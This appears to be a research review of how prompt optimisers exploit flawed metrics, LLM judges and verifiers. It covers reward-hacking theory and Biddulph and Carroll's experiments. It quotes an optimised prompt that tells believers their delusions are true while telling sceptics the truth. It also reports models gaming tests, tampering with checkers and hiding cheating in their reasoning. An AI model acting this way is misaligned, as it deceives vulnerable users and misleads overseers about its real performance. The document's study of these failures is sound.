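No human graded the test answers. Elganayni and colleagues did read the answers to the ten questions whose scores had risen the most. The original answers were weak, and the new ones were more detailed, legally plausible and closer to the method that German-speaking law schools teach. But one would most expect real improvements among the largest gains, so these ten are weak evidence about the average answer. All the improved answers were also longer, and the judges did not mark them down for it even when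 they commented on the wordiness. Better answers to law exams are often longer, but the results would look the same if both judges simply gave higher scores to long, well-organised answers.

The judges' earlier record doesn't settle this either. Fan and colleagues had three legal experts grade 50 answers independently, then took the lowest score from three models, including Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. For 34 to 37 of the answers, depending on which expert they left out, this score was closer to the other two experts' average than the left-out expert's score was. That result supports using the lowest score of a group. Among single judges, they found that only proprietary models and very large reasoning models consistently did better than the experts.

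Elganayni and colleagues used their two judges separately in nearly all their runs. When they tuned Qwen3-32B's prompt on the minimum of the judges' scores, the model gained only 0.79 points, which is within the margin of error. They attribute this to conflicting feedback from the judges, but it could also mean that the stricter metric left less room for improvement. The 50 answers in the experts' test did not come from prompts tuned to score well with these judges, and a judge that is reliable on ordinary answers may be less reliable on answers from tuned prompts.

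*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that judges from different developers can miss the same errors. Zhou trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K mathematics problems. The model had to answer without first reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

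The new mistakes also misled two judges that had taken no part in the training. A Llama judge accepted 57% of wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge from Google accepted 92%, up from 76%. So when a second judge also rates an answer as improved, the answer may only have become more convincing.

There are two reasons not to apply this directly to the law exams. Zhou's judges had no reference answer, while the LEXam judges had the professor's solution, which should make a plausible mistake easier to catch. Zhou also changed the model's weights, which allows more precise adjustments than changing a prompt.

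The second difference may matter less than it seems, because Zhou got a similar result without training. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then acted as judge and chose one program per problem. The judge accepted nearly all the chosen programs, but only 29% of them passed the hidden tests, compared with 27% without selection. A prompt optimiser also generates candidates and keeps the ones that score best.

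Wu and colleagues tested their gains more thoroughly than Elganayni and colleagues did. They compared PDO's prompts with those of a simpler optimiser that also needs no labels, using questions from a search engine. The original judge scored PDO 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale. Four other models, which could see the reference answers, scored it between 0.09 and 0.20 points higher.

They also showed pairs of answers to ten graduate students, without revealing which prompt had produced each answer. On average, 87% of the students preferred the answer that the original judge had scored higher. The test had only 20 pairs, all chosen because the judge had scored the two answers differently, but the legal study lacks even this kind of evidence. Lawyers could provide it by grading a random sample of old and new exam answers without knowing which were which.

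### Trying to repair the judge

If an optimiser exploits a judge's preferences, the natural response is to write the judge better instructions. Wahi tried this over six rounds with the judge of software repositories. In each round, the judge rated all 54 repositories, and Wahi counted how many ratings exactly matched the reference.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
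|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | A maximum score for programs that leak memory | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | A maximum score for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 of 54 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 of 54 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

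Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement, even though two of them targeted faults that the judge was known to overlook. The sixth round kept the same rubric and only required the judge to write its reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

The order of the score and the reasons matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. If the score comes first, the reasons can't influence it, and they become a justification for a number the model has already written.

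The improvement is small, at five more repositories than in the fifth round and three more than at the start. But reruns usually differ by only one case, and the average error also fell, so the improvement is probably real for these repositories.

Another model supplied most of the reference ratings, so some of the judge's gain could be closer agreement with that model's ratings rather than with people's. Wahi also did not test whether the new judge was harder for an optimiser to exploit, and agreement with people on ordinary cases does not show that it was.

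Zhou found a much larger effect from a similar change. Telling the judge to work out the answer independently before deciding did not help much, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the same model had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was marking, it accepted 1.2% of the same wrong answers. Apparently, seeing a proposed solution was enough to sway the judge, even when it was told to do its own calculation.

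Zhou then used a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. When this judge's verdicts served as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the model had not learned to fool it.

This method needs a judge that can solve the problem. In the coding experiment, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, so it works for mathematics but not for a legal essay.

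### When someone tampers with the feedback

An optimiser is also vulnerable to deliberate tampering with its scores. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that tampered feedback damaged the safety of the resulting prompt much more than planting harmful queries among the examples did. Harmful queries alone made the prompt less safe when the optimiser used some measures of answer quality, but not others.

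## Why search finds the gap between metric and task

An optimiser can choose a bad prompt even when nobody tampers with its scores. Almost every metric overrates some outputs, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts tends to keep prompts that produce those outputs. The damage depends on which outputs the metric overrates and whether the search can find prompts that produce them.

### Errors that change the ranking

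An inaccurate metric need not mislead a search. If a metric scores every output 0.1 too high, prompts with true averages of 0.60 and 0.70 score 0.70 and 0.80, and the optimiser still picks the better one. Wahi (2026) uses a constant error like this to show the same thing in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical follow-up to the field report on LLM judges.

An error in the metric can cause harm when it changes the order of the candidates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference. But a prompt optimiser compares average scores, so a metric can rank individual outputs correctly and still rank the prompts wrongly.

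Suppose that answers have a true quality between 0 and 1, and that the metric passes any answer with a quality of at least 0.5. Half of one prompt's answers are perfect and the other half have a quality of 0.4, so its average quality is 0.70 and its pass rate is 50%. Another prompt's answers all have a quality of exactly 0.5, so its pass rate is 100%. The metric gives the second prompt a higher score despite its lower average quality, even though it never scores a worse individual answer above a better one.

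Wang and colleagues trace such failures to compression. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof can get the same score as a fabricated one, and the two opposite failures on PUPA both score 0.5. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the inevitable result of optimising against compressed scores. Wahi disagrees, because a single number can still rank outputs in the order a particular task needs. Wahi seems right, since exact match loses nothing on a question with one short answer, but few of the tasks people give to prompt optimisers are that simple.

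### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They compare two reward functions over a set of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on that set if it contains two policies, π and π′, such that

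J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A metric is unsafe if switching from one policy to another can raise the score while making the results worse. For a prompt optimiser, each policy is the task model's behaviour under one of the prompts the search could write. The same metric can therefore be safe for choosing among five hand-written prompts but unsafe for an open-ended search.

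Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of proxy and true reward is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

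The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe only if a robot follows a fixed plan. If robots can act at random, a worse one can score higher on the proxy. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, averages 0.6 on both the proxy and true value. One that cleans the attic on half of the days and the kitchen every day averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true value.

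Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to prompts, because a length limit makes their number finite. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward without rating them all equal. This doesn't help much in practice, since nobody can check a given metric against every prompt that fits in a context window.

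A hackable pair makes hacking possible but doesn't guarantee it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies that no search would find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter that its reward would undervalue doing so. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, the optimised one and a reference. The equivalent test for prompts is whether the final prompt scores higher than the starting prompt but does the task worse.

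### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that make a score diverge from the goal.

Regressional failure comes from random error in the measurement, the source of the luck in a winning prompt's validation score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed:

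expected true lead = measured lead × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, half of the measured lead is real. The factor is always positive, so a higher score still predicts a better prompt, but by less than the measured lead.

This reassurance depends on large errors being rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. A judge that is usually accurate but occasionally gives full marks to nonsense would therefore be a worry.

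Extremal failure occurs when the search moves to outputs unlike those on which the measure worked. Among a model's ordinary answers, longer ones may be better, so a judge that favours length looks accurate. But a prompt that demands more and more detail eventually produces padding, which the judge still rewards. The relationship between score and quality can also change abruptly, as it did in Wahi's code-review case when the prompt lost its rubric and the score began to measure the parser's default rating instead of the judge. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal failure to extrapolation and regressional failure to interpolation, and notes that a sharp change in behaviour is harder to anticipate.

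Causal failure happens when someone acts on the measure directly, or on something connected to it, and breaks its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. The preamble of approved phrases in Wahi's compliance suites worked much the same way. Explanations from someone who understands a contract probably contain those phrases more often, so the phrases are evidence of understanding. They stop being evidence once the prompt adds them to every explanation.

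Adversarial failure requires a second party with goals of its own, such as the attackers in Zhao and colleagues' study who tampered with an optimiser's feedback. It can also come from incentives, as in the cobra effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant mention. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred more to collect the reward. Similarly, a team whose bonus depends on a benchmark score might write phrases that raise the judge's score into the starting prompt.

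In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, but warned that later models might. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewriting tests and exploiting logging systems among the known types of reward hacking in models that use tools.

The four kinds often occur together, and the same prompt can fit more than one.

### Five outputs and two flawed metrics

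Wahi works through a small example with exact numbers, in which a model can produce five outputs and two metrics each overrate some of them.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

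Metric A scores the three common outputs almost correctly but gives its top scores to outputs d and e, which are rare and poor. Metric B scores every output almost correctly except output a, which is both the most common and the worst.

The optimiser here is best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. To find the chance of each result, list the outputs from the lowest score to the highest, and let F_i be the total probability of output i and everything below it. All n draws are at or below i with probability F_i to the power n, so the chance that i is the winner is

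q_n(i) = F_i^n − F_(i−1)^n

Under metric A, the totals for a to e are 0.50, 0.80, 0.96, 0.995 and 1. With eight draws, the chance that c wins is 0.96^8 − 0.80^8 = 0.721 − 0.168 = 0.554. The same calculation gives 0.164 for b, 0.239 for d and 0.039 for e, so the average true quality is

0.5 × 0.164 + 0.9 × 0.554 + 0.4 × 0.239 + 0.1 × 0.039 = 0.68

Output a adds nothing, because its quality is zero. The table gives the averages for other numbers of draws, calculated from Wahi's values.

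| Draws (n) | Metric A | True quality under A | Metric B | True quality under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under metric A, a little selection helps a lot because it replaces the worthless output a with b and c. True quality peaks at eight draws. Larger batches are more likely to contain d or e, which the metric overrates, and by 100 draws the results are worse than with no selection. Output e appears only once in 200 draws on average, but a batch of 1,000 almost always contains one.

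Under metric B, true quality starts to fall immediately. The overrated output already makes up half of what the model produces, so choosing the higher-scoring of two draws raises its share to 75% and lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. Without selection, metric A's average is within 0.01 of the true average, and only 4% of outputs have an error above 0.10, so a check on a few dozen ordinary outputs might well find nothing wrong. The same check would immediately reveal metric B's error, because half of the outputs score 0.90 when they should score 0. A metric can therefore pass a careful check on ordinary outputs and still fail badly when a search selects for high scores.

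Wahi adds a crude stand-in for a prompt, which can shift probability towards e or towards a, but only along a fixed path and by a limited amount. The setting that scores best under metric A has a true quality of 0.60, because the path ends before e becomes dominant. The setting that scores best under metric B has a true quality of 0.04. The limit on how far probability could shift helped against a rare error but hardly at all against a common one. Real prompts don't follow a fixed path, and Wahi does not claim that they do.

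### What a limit on behaviour can guarantee

If trouble comes from moving too far from the model's ordinary behaviour, a natural safeguard is to limit the movement. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, with π₀ as the original policy and π as the new one, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. KL is zero if the two policies behave identically, grows as the new policy favours outputs that were rare under the old one, and is infinite if the new policy produces an output that the old one never could. For a task with many inputs, Wahi averages KL over the inputs.

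Let g be the gap between a policy's average score and its average true quality. Wahi's bound is

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M × √(KL / 2)

where M is the width of the range of the metric's errors. Metric A's errors run from −0.10 on c to +0.90 on e, so M is 1. For metric B, M is 0.95.

An average can change by at most M times the share of probability that has moved from some outputs to others. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, this share is at most √(KL / 2), which gives the bound M√(KL / 2).

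The bound is quite tight for metric B with two draws. The KL divergence is only 0.17, so the gap can change by at most 0.27, and it grows by 0.23. For metric A with 1,000 draws, the KL divergence is about 5.2 and the bound is 1.6, which is useless because the gap can never exceed 1 when scores lie between 0 and 1. Even a tight bound limits only the extra disagreement between the metric and the truth, and does not guarantee better performance on the task.

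Best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so capping the number of draws also caps the KL divergence. Capping a prompt's length or the number of edits does not, because even a short edit can change the model's behaviour a lot. Suppose that a screening model excludes a certain paper 99% of the time. Adding the sentence "Always answer include" could make it include the paper every time, giving a KL divergence of ln(1 / 0.01), or 4.6, on that paper. Adding several pages that restate what the model already does might give a KL divergence near zero.

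Wahi points out further weaknesses of edit limits. One edit can replace a large block of text, a limit per round does not limit the total over many rounds, and a short rule can still contain the answer to a particular test case. The KL bound does not apply to these limits, but they are a good idea because they make each change easier for a person to review.

Even a true limit on KL is not enough to determine which method is safer. Wahi shows this with three equally likely outputs, all with a true quality of 0, and a metric that wrongly gives the middle one a score of 1. The example compares two sets of policies that both contain the original, one with a distant alternative and the other with a near one.

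| | Probabilities of the three outputs | KL from the original | Average score, all of it error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Distant alternative | 0.700, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Near alternative | 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

In the set with the distant alternative, the largest error is 0.333, which is the original policy's error. In the set with the near alternative, the largest error is 0.400, even though the near policy is only about a twentieth as far from the original in KL divergence. This is because the near policy moved towards the metric's mistake, while the distant one moved away from it. True quality is the same for every policy in this example, so it shows only how much a metric can overrate a policy.

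If one method can produce every policy that another can, its worst possible gap between metric and task is at least as large. Allowing longer prompts while keeping all the short ones can therefore never reduce the worst possible gap. The search may not find that worst case, though, and a focused search over few prompts may find an exploit that a broader one misses.

### From reward models to verifiers

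The experiments behind this theory changed a model's weights or selected among its outputs. None optimised a prompt, so their curves and thresholds apply to prompts only by analogy.

Gao and colleagues produced the classic curves in 2022, using models of the GPT-3 generation. They worked with reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in their place and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, through best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the large reward model scored the resulting answers.

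The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain under best-of-n selection followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at α/β, so optimising to twice the peak distance wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs of up to 1,000 draws and then tested it with 60,000, where it still fitted. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

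They attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, because regressional failure with well-behaved noise can't make the true score fall. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection for a similar effect, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare methods. This fits Wahi's example with the near and distant alternatives. The true score in these experiments came from a model, so the experiments can't show how far that model departs from what people want.

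Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-n selection and some related methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In Wahi's example, metric A makes quality rise and then fall, while metric B makes it fall from the start.

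Because there is at most one peak, Khalaf and colleagues can calculate the best amount of selection if they have a sample of outputs with true scores. In one test, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about 50 draws onwards, a softer form of selection, which sometimes keeps a response other than the top-scoring one, achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n selection. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, it was best not to select.

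The theorem assumes that each increase in selection shifts probability smoothly towards higher-scoring outputs. A prompt optimiser doesn't work like that, since each rewrite can change the behaviour in a new direction. True quality could fall, recover and fall again during a search. Someone who measures it only occasionally can't assume that it peaked just before the first dip, or that a good result at round 10 means quality was also good at round 5.

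*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects answers. The verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 0.60 to 0.90 and q from 0.30 to 0.60, the reward rises by half, but the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 36%.

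In their simplest simulations, the outcome depended on how common the accepted errors were at the start. When these errors made up 10% of accepted answers, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. This matches Wahi's example, where an error on a common output did damage immediately.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The set-up made this failure likely, because 30% of the examples they first trained the model on copied the hint, but the result still shows that a high acceptance rate can coincide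 with very low accuracy.

Moya and colleagues' most general result is that nobody can detect from the training record alone that a verifier has accepted wrong answers. The record would be the same if those answers were correct, because the verifier would return the same verdicts. More data from the same verifier does not help. They prove this for changes to a model's weights, but the reasoning doesn't depend on what the optimiser does with the verdicts, so it should apply fully to a prompt optimiser that learns only from scores. Feedback text would help only if it drew on another source of information about correctness.

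Independent checks can supply that information. Moya and colleagues had a random quarter of the accepted answers audited for correctness and used the results to adjust the training. With this method, 95.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when all the accepted answers were audited. Their correction works on the gradients that update a model's weights, which a prompt optimiser doesn't have. The closest equivalent would be to include the audit results in the score used to choose which prompts to keep, but they did not test that.

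## What prompts learn from an exploitable reward

Most of the evidence that search exploits a flawed metric comes from methods that change a model's weights or choose among its outputs. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested prompts directly in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, ran GEPA and reinforcement learning on each, and compared what the two methods learned.

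Pan and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that a model can exploit a reward without any change to its weights, when it receives feedback during a conversation or repeatedly refines its own work. Wahi points out that a shortcut found in one such loop may spoil only one answer, but a shortcut written into a shared prompt affects every later answer.

Biddulph and Carroll were interested in whether people can see the shortcut. Reinforcement learning stores its strategies in the weights, where nobody can read them. The usual way to catch an exploit is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. However, some models answer without writing any reasoning, and a decision made quickly may not appear in the chain of thought. A chain of thought also covers only one case, and editing it doesn't change what the model has learned. An optimised prompt applies to every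 case, and anyone can delete a line from it.

### Three flawed rewards

Hinted MMLU is based on MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions. Half of the questions come with a hint that suggests a wrong answer, sometimes as a fake Python script that appears to do the marking. The reward goes to the hinted answer if there is a hint, and to the right answer otherwise.

In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. The model sees notes from each user's past conversations, which show whether the user follows AI advice without question or checks it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users but not with the sceptical ones. Biddulph and Carroll meant this setup to capture how training on user feedback can teach a model to flatter people.

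In Word Chain, the model builds a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a familiar phrase. ROCK, ROLL, DICE works because of "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". The model must also criticise its own chain, and an LLM judge reads the criticism while scoring. If the model calls a link weak, the judge may reject that link, so the model can score higher by calling every link fine.

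The table gives illustrative figures, not experimental results, for an idealised version of the first two rewards. The calculations assume that the model gets 80% of the questions right when it ignores hints, that its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, that half of the users are trusting, and that each reply scores 1 or 0.

| Setting | Policy | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
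| Hinted MMLU | Ignore the hints | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Hinted MMLU | Follow every hint | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Correct everyone | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Agree with everyone | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Agree only with trusting users | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In both settings, the policy with the highest measured reward gets half the true reward of an honest policy. Agreeing with everyone scores no better than correcting everyone, so the sycophancy reward gives the model an incentive to tell the two kinds of user apart.

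Both of these rewards explicitly give high scores to bad behaviour, which few real teams would do on purpose. Word Chain is closer to a mistake that a real team might make. Its scoring rule is reasonable, but the text being assessed can influence the judge.

### A prompt that sorts its users

One prompt that GEPA produced for Targeted Sycophancy starts by telling the model to read the notes and "Determine the Reality" for the user. A "Skeptic" consults doctors or lawyers, checks facts and follows regulations. For a Skeptic, reality is science, and the model should treat the user's suspicion as a delusion, a stress reaction or an error of thinking. A "Believer" acts on advice without review. For a Believer, reality is "Conspiracy/Magic", and the model should confirm the suspicion and support it with talk of hidden technology.

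The prompt's sample replies tell a sceptic who thinks their tiles are tracking them that there is no scientific evidence for this and that a mental health professional could help. They tell a believer that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and advise buying signal-blocking pouches.

Anyone reading this prompt would see that it is wrong, because it gives the truth to users who would have checked the answer and the delusion to those who will act on whatever they hear.

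The optimised prompts also reflect a harmless part of the reward. One criterion required replies to sceptical users to suggest talking to a human, and the prompts often recommend therapists to these users.

Much of the rest of the prompt is about style, such as bolding the first few words of most paragraphs. Biddulph and Carroll developed a way to shorten prompts by automatically removing the parts that don't contribute to the reward. The short version of this prompt has no formatting rules, but it keeps the signs for telling the users apart and the response for each kind of user. Shortening prompts this way should help reviewers, because GEPA's prompts are long and superfluous advice can hide the few lines that raise the score.

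### Prompts compared with chains of thought

Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA-prompted models with models trained by reinforcement learning that exploited the reward about as often. They checked whether the GEPA prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it.

In all three settings, prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it in "a significant majority of cases", while the trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently. In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models sometimes wrote that they didn't really believe the user's idea, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently. The post that introduced the paper in February 2026 gives no percentages for these results, so it supports the direction of the difference but not its size.

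The choice of tasks also favoured the prompts. Biddulph and Carroll picked tasks where a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it, so its chain of thought should reveal least there. They say that exploits in programming tasks are usually visible in the reasoning because they take planning.

Prohibiting cheating in the prompt may not prevent it in programming tasks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes four models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. When the prompt prohibited cheating, the models began cheating later and did it less often, but they did not stop, and they often hid or disguised it in their reasoning. In one case, a model correctly identified the tricks as cheating, then presented its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

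An optimised prompt leaves less room for this kind of disguise, because the task model has to act on it. An instruction too obscure for a reader to understand will often be too obscure for the task model to follow, in which case it won't raise the score.

### Deleting the exploit

If an exploit is written in the prompt, someone can remove it. Biddulph and Carroll call this prompt sanitisation. They had a language model delete the parts of each optimised prompt that described an exploit and keep the rest. The measured reward generally fell, the true reward rose, and the prompted model exploited the flaw in the reward less often.

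In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the measured and true rewards are a hackable pair, so sanitisation has to come after optimisation. If GEPA continued from the cleaned prompt with the same reward, a rewrite that restored the deleted lines would raise the score and probably pass the gate. A lasting fix has to change the reward, and the optimised prompt can help with that. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that reading the Hinted MMLU prompt could lead a team to scrub accidental hints from its training data, and reading the Word Chain prompt could lead it to remove the model's commentary before the judge sees the answer.

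Optimisation is worthwhile only if the sanitised prompt does the task better than the starting prompt, not just better than the prompt that exploits the reward. Biddulph and Carroll report that sanitisation preserves legitimate gains, but the two instructions left after they sanitised the short sycophancy prompt are not obviously good advice. One supplies the opening "There is no scientific evidence..." and tells the model to cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue. The other asks for recommendations that sound professional, such as therapy.

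This works in Targeted Sycophancy because every user has a false or speculative idea. Someone with a well-founded worry could get the same dismissal. Deleting the exploit does not fix the other ways a prompt is fitted to its training examples.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that deletion had a similar effect in models trained by reinforcement learning. The models had to write an arithmetic expression from given numbers, and they could cheat by tampering with the code that checked it. The researchers added a sentence related to the loophole to the training prompts, and two Qwen models learned to cheat nearly every time. Although training had changed the models' weights, the cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed the sentence for testing.

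### Exploits that the prompt doesn't describe

If the task model already exploits a flaw in the reward, instructing it to do so doesn't raise the score, so the optimised prompt may never mention the exploit.

This happened in an early version of Word Chain. The request told the model to assess its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism, even before optimisation. Biddulph and Carroll had to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid, so that the model started with honest behaviour that optimisation could degrade. A clean optimised prompt is therefore weak evidence that a reward is sound, unless someone has also checked how the model behaves under the starting prompt.

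In a few cases, the sanitising model removed the main description of an exploit but left lines that encouraged it indirectly. One such line for Hinted MMLU, which described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", made the model copy answers from the fake scripts more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Worked examples of the bad behaviour can also encourage it without any explanation. In all these cases, the model exploited the reward less than with the full prompt.

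Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably find such lines by looking for anything odd. The jargon looks odd in advice for anxious users, but the line about a grading script is harder to spot because it would look normal in a prompt for a coding tool. It is safer to measure how often the model exploits the reward after sanitisation, but that requires knowing what the exploit is.

A prompt can be unreadable and still work. GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to choose tokens, can steer a model with random-looking strings. Biddulph and Carroll never saw an uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless somebody trains the reflection model to write that way.

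### The missing tax rules

Reading the final prompt helps less when the optimiser has removed something. Wahi describes such a case in the field report on contract review.

A program converted human reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the contract clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment explained how it broke the rules. One agreement lacked tax clauses mandatory in its jurisdiction, but the program labelled it compliant. The task model correctly reported the omission, and the metric counted this as a false positive.

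Because the label was wrong, the optimiser treated the correct answer as an error. It deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt, which made the model's answers match the label.

Suppose that k agreements in a dataset lack the tax clauses, and that w of them have the wrong label. A prompt with the tax rules flags all k and gets credit for k − w, while a prompt without the rules flags none and gets credit for w. Deleting the rules therefore raises the score whenever more than half of these k labels are wrong. Wahi's compliance suites have fewer than 20 cases each, so very few can be about missing tax clauses. If a suite has only one such case and its label is wrong, deleting the rules raises the score.

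Wahi describes one affected agreement, so the case shows how the damage happens but not how common it is. As with the parser that filled in a rating of 3, the cause is a default value that nobody thought of as part of the metric.

The resulting prompt's remaining rules could all be sensible, so only a comparison with the previous version would show that the tax rules had gone. Such comparisons are easy because, as Wahi notes in the framework paper, people can keep old versions of a prompt, compare them and go back to one. But a reviewer has to look at the deletions as well as the additions, and know that the deleted rules were correct.

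### How easy it is to recognise an exploit

The sceptic-and-believer prompt is easy to spot because its instructions are outrageous. The preamble of approved phrases that satisfied Wahi's compliance judge was also in plain English, but it looked much more innocent because many companies would want a contract reviewer to use standard terms. Only a separate measurement exposed the preamble.

Biddulph and Carroll also knew what to look for, because they had built the flaws themselves. A harder test would be to give reviewers a mix of prompts optimised against sound and flawed rewards, without telling them which is which, and count how many exploits they find and how many harmless instructions they reject.

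Even a reviewer who understands every sentence of a prompt may misjudge what it will do. Han and Kim's task model, for example, often broke a JSON-only rule that was still in its prompt. Wahi notes more generally that a readable prompt doesn't make the model's behaviour transparent, because the same instruction can affect different inputs differently.

Long prompts are harder to review, and *PrefPO*, by Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, reports that existing optimisers tend to write verbose and repetitive ones. Biddulph and Carroll's shortening method helps, but it keeps whatever raises the reward, including exploits. These are easier to find in the shorter prompt but no easier to recognise as exploits.

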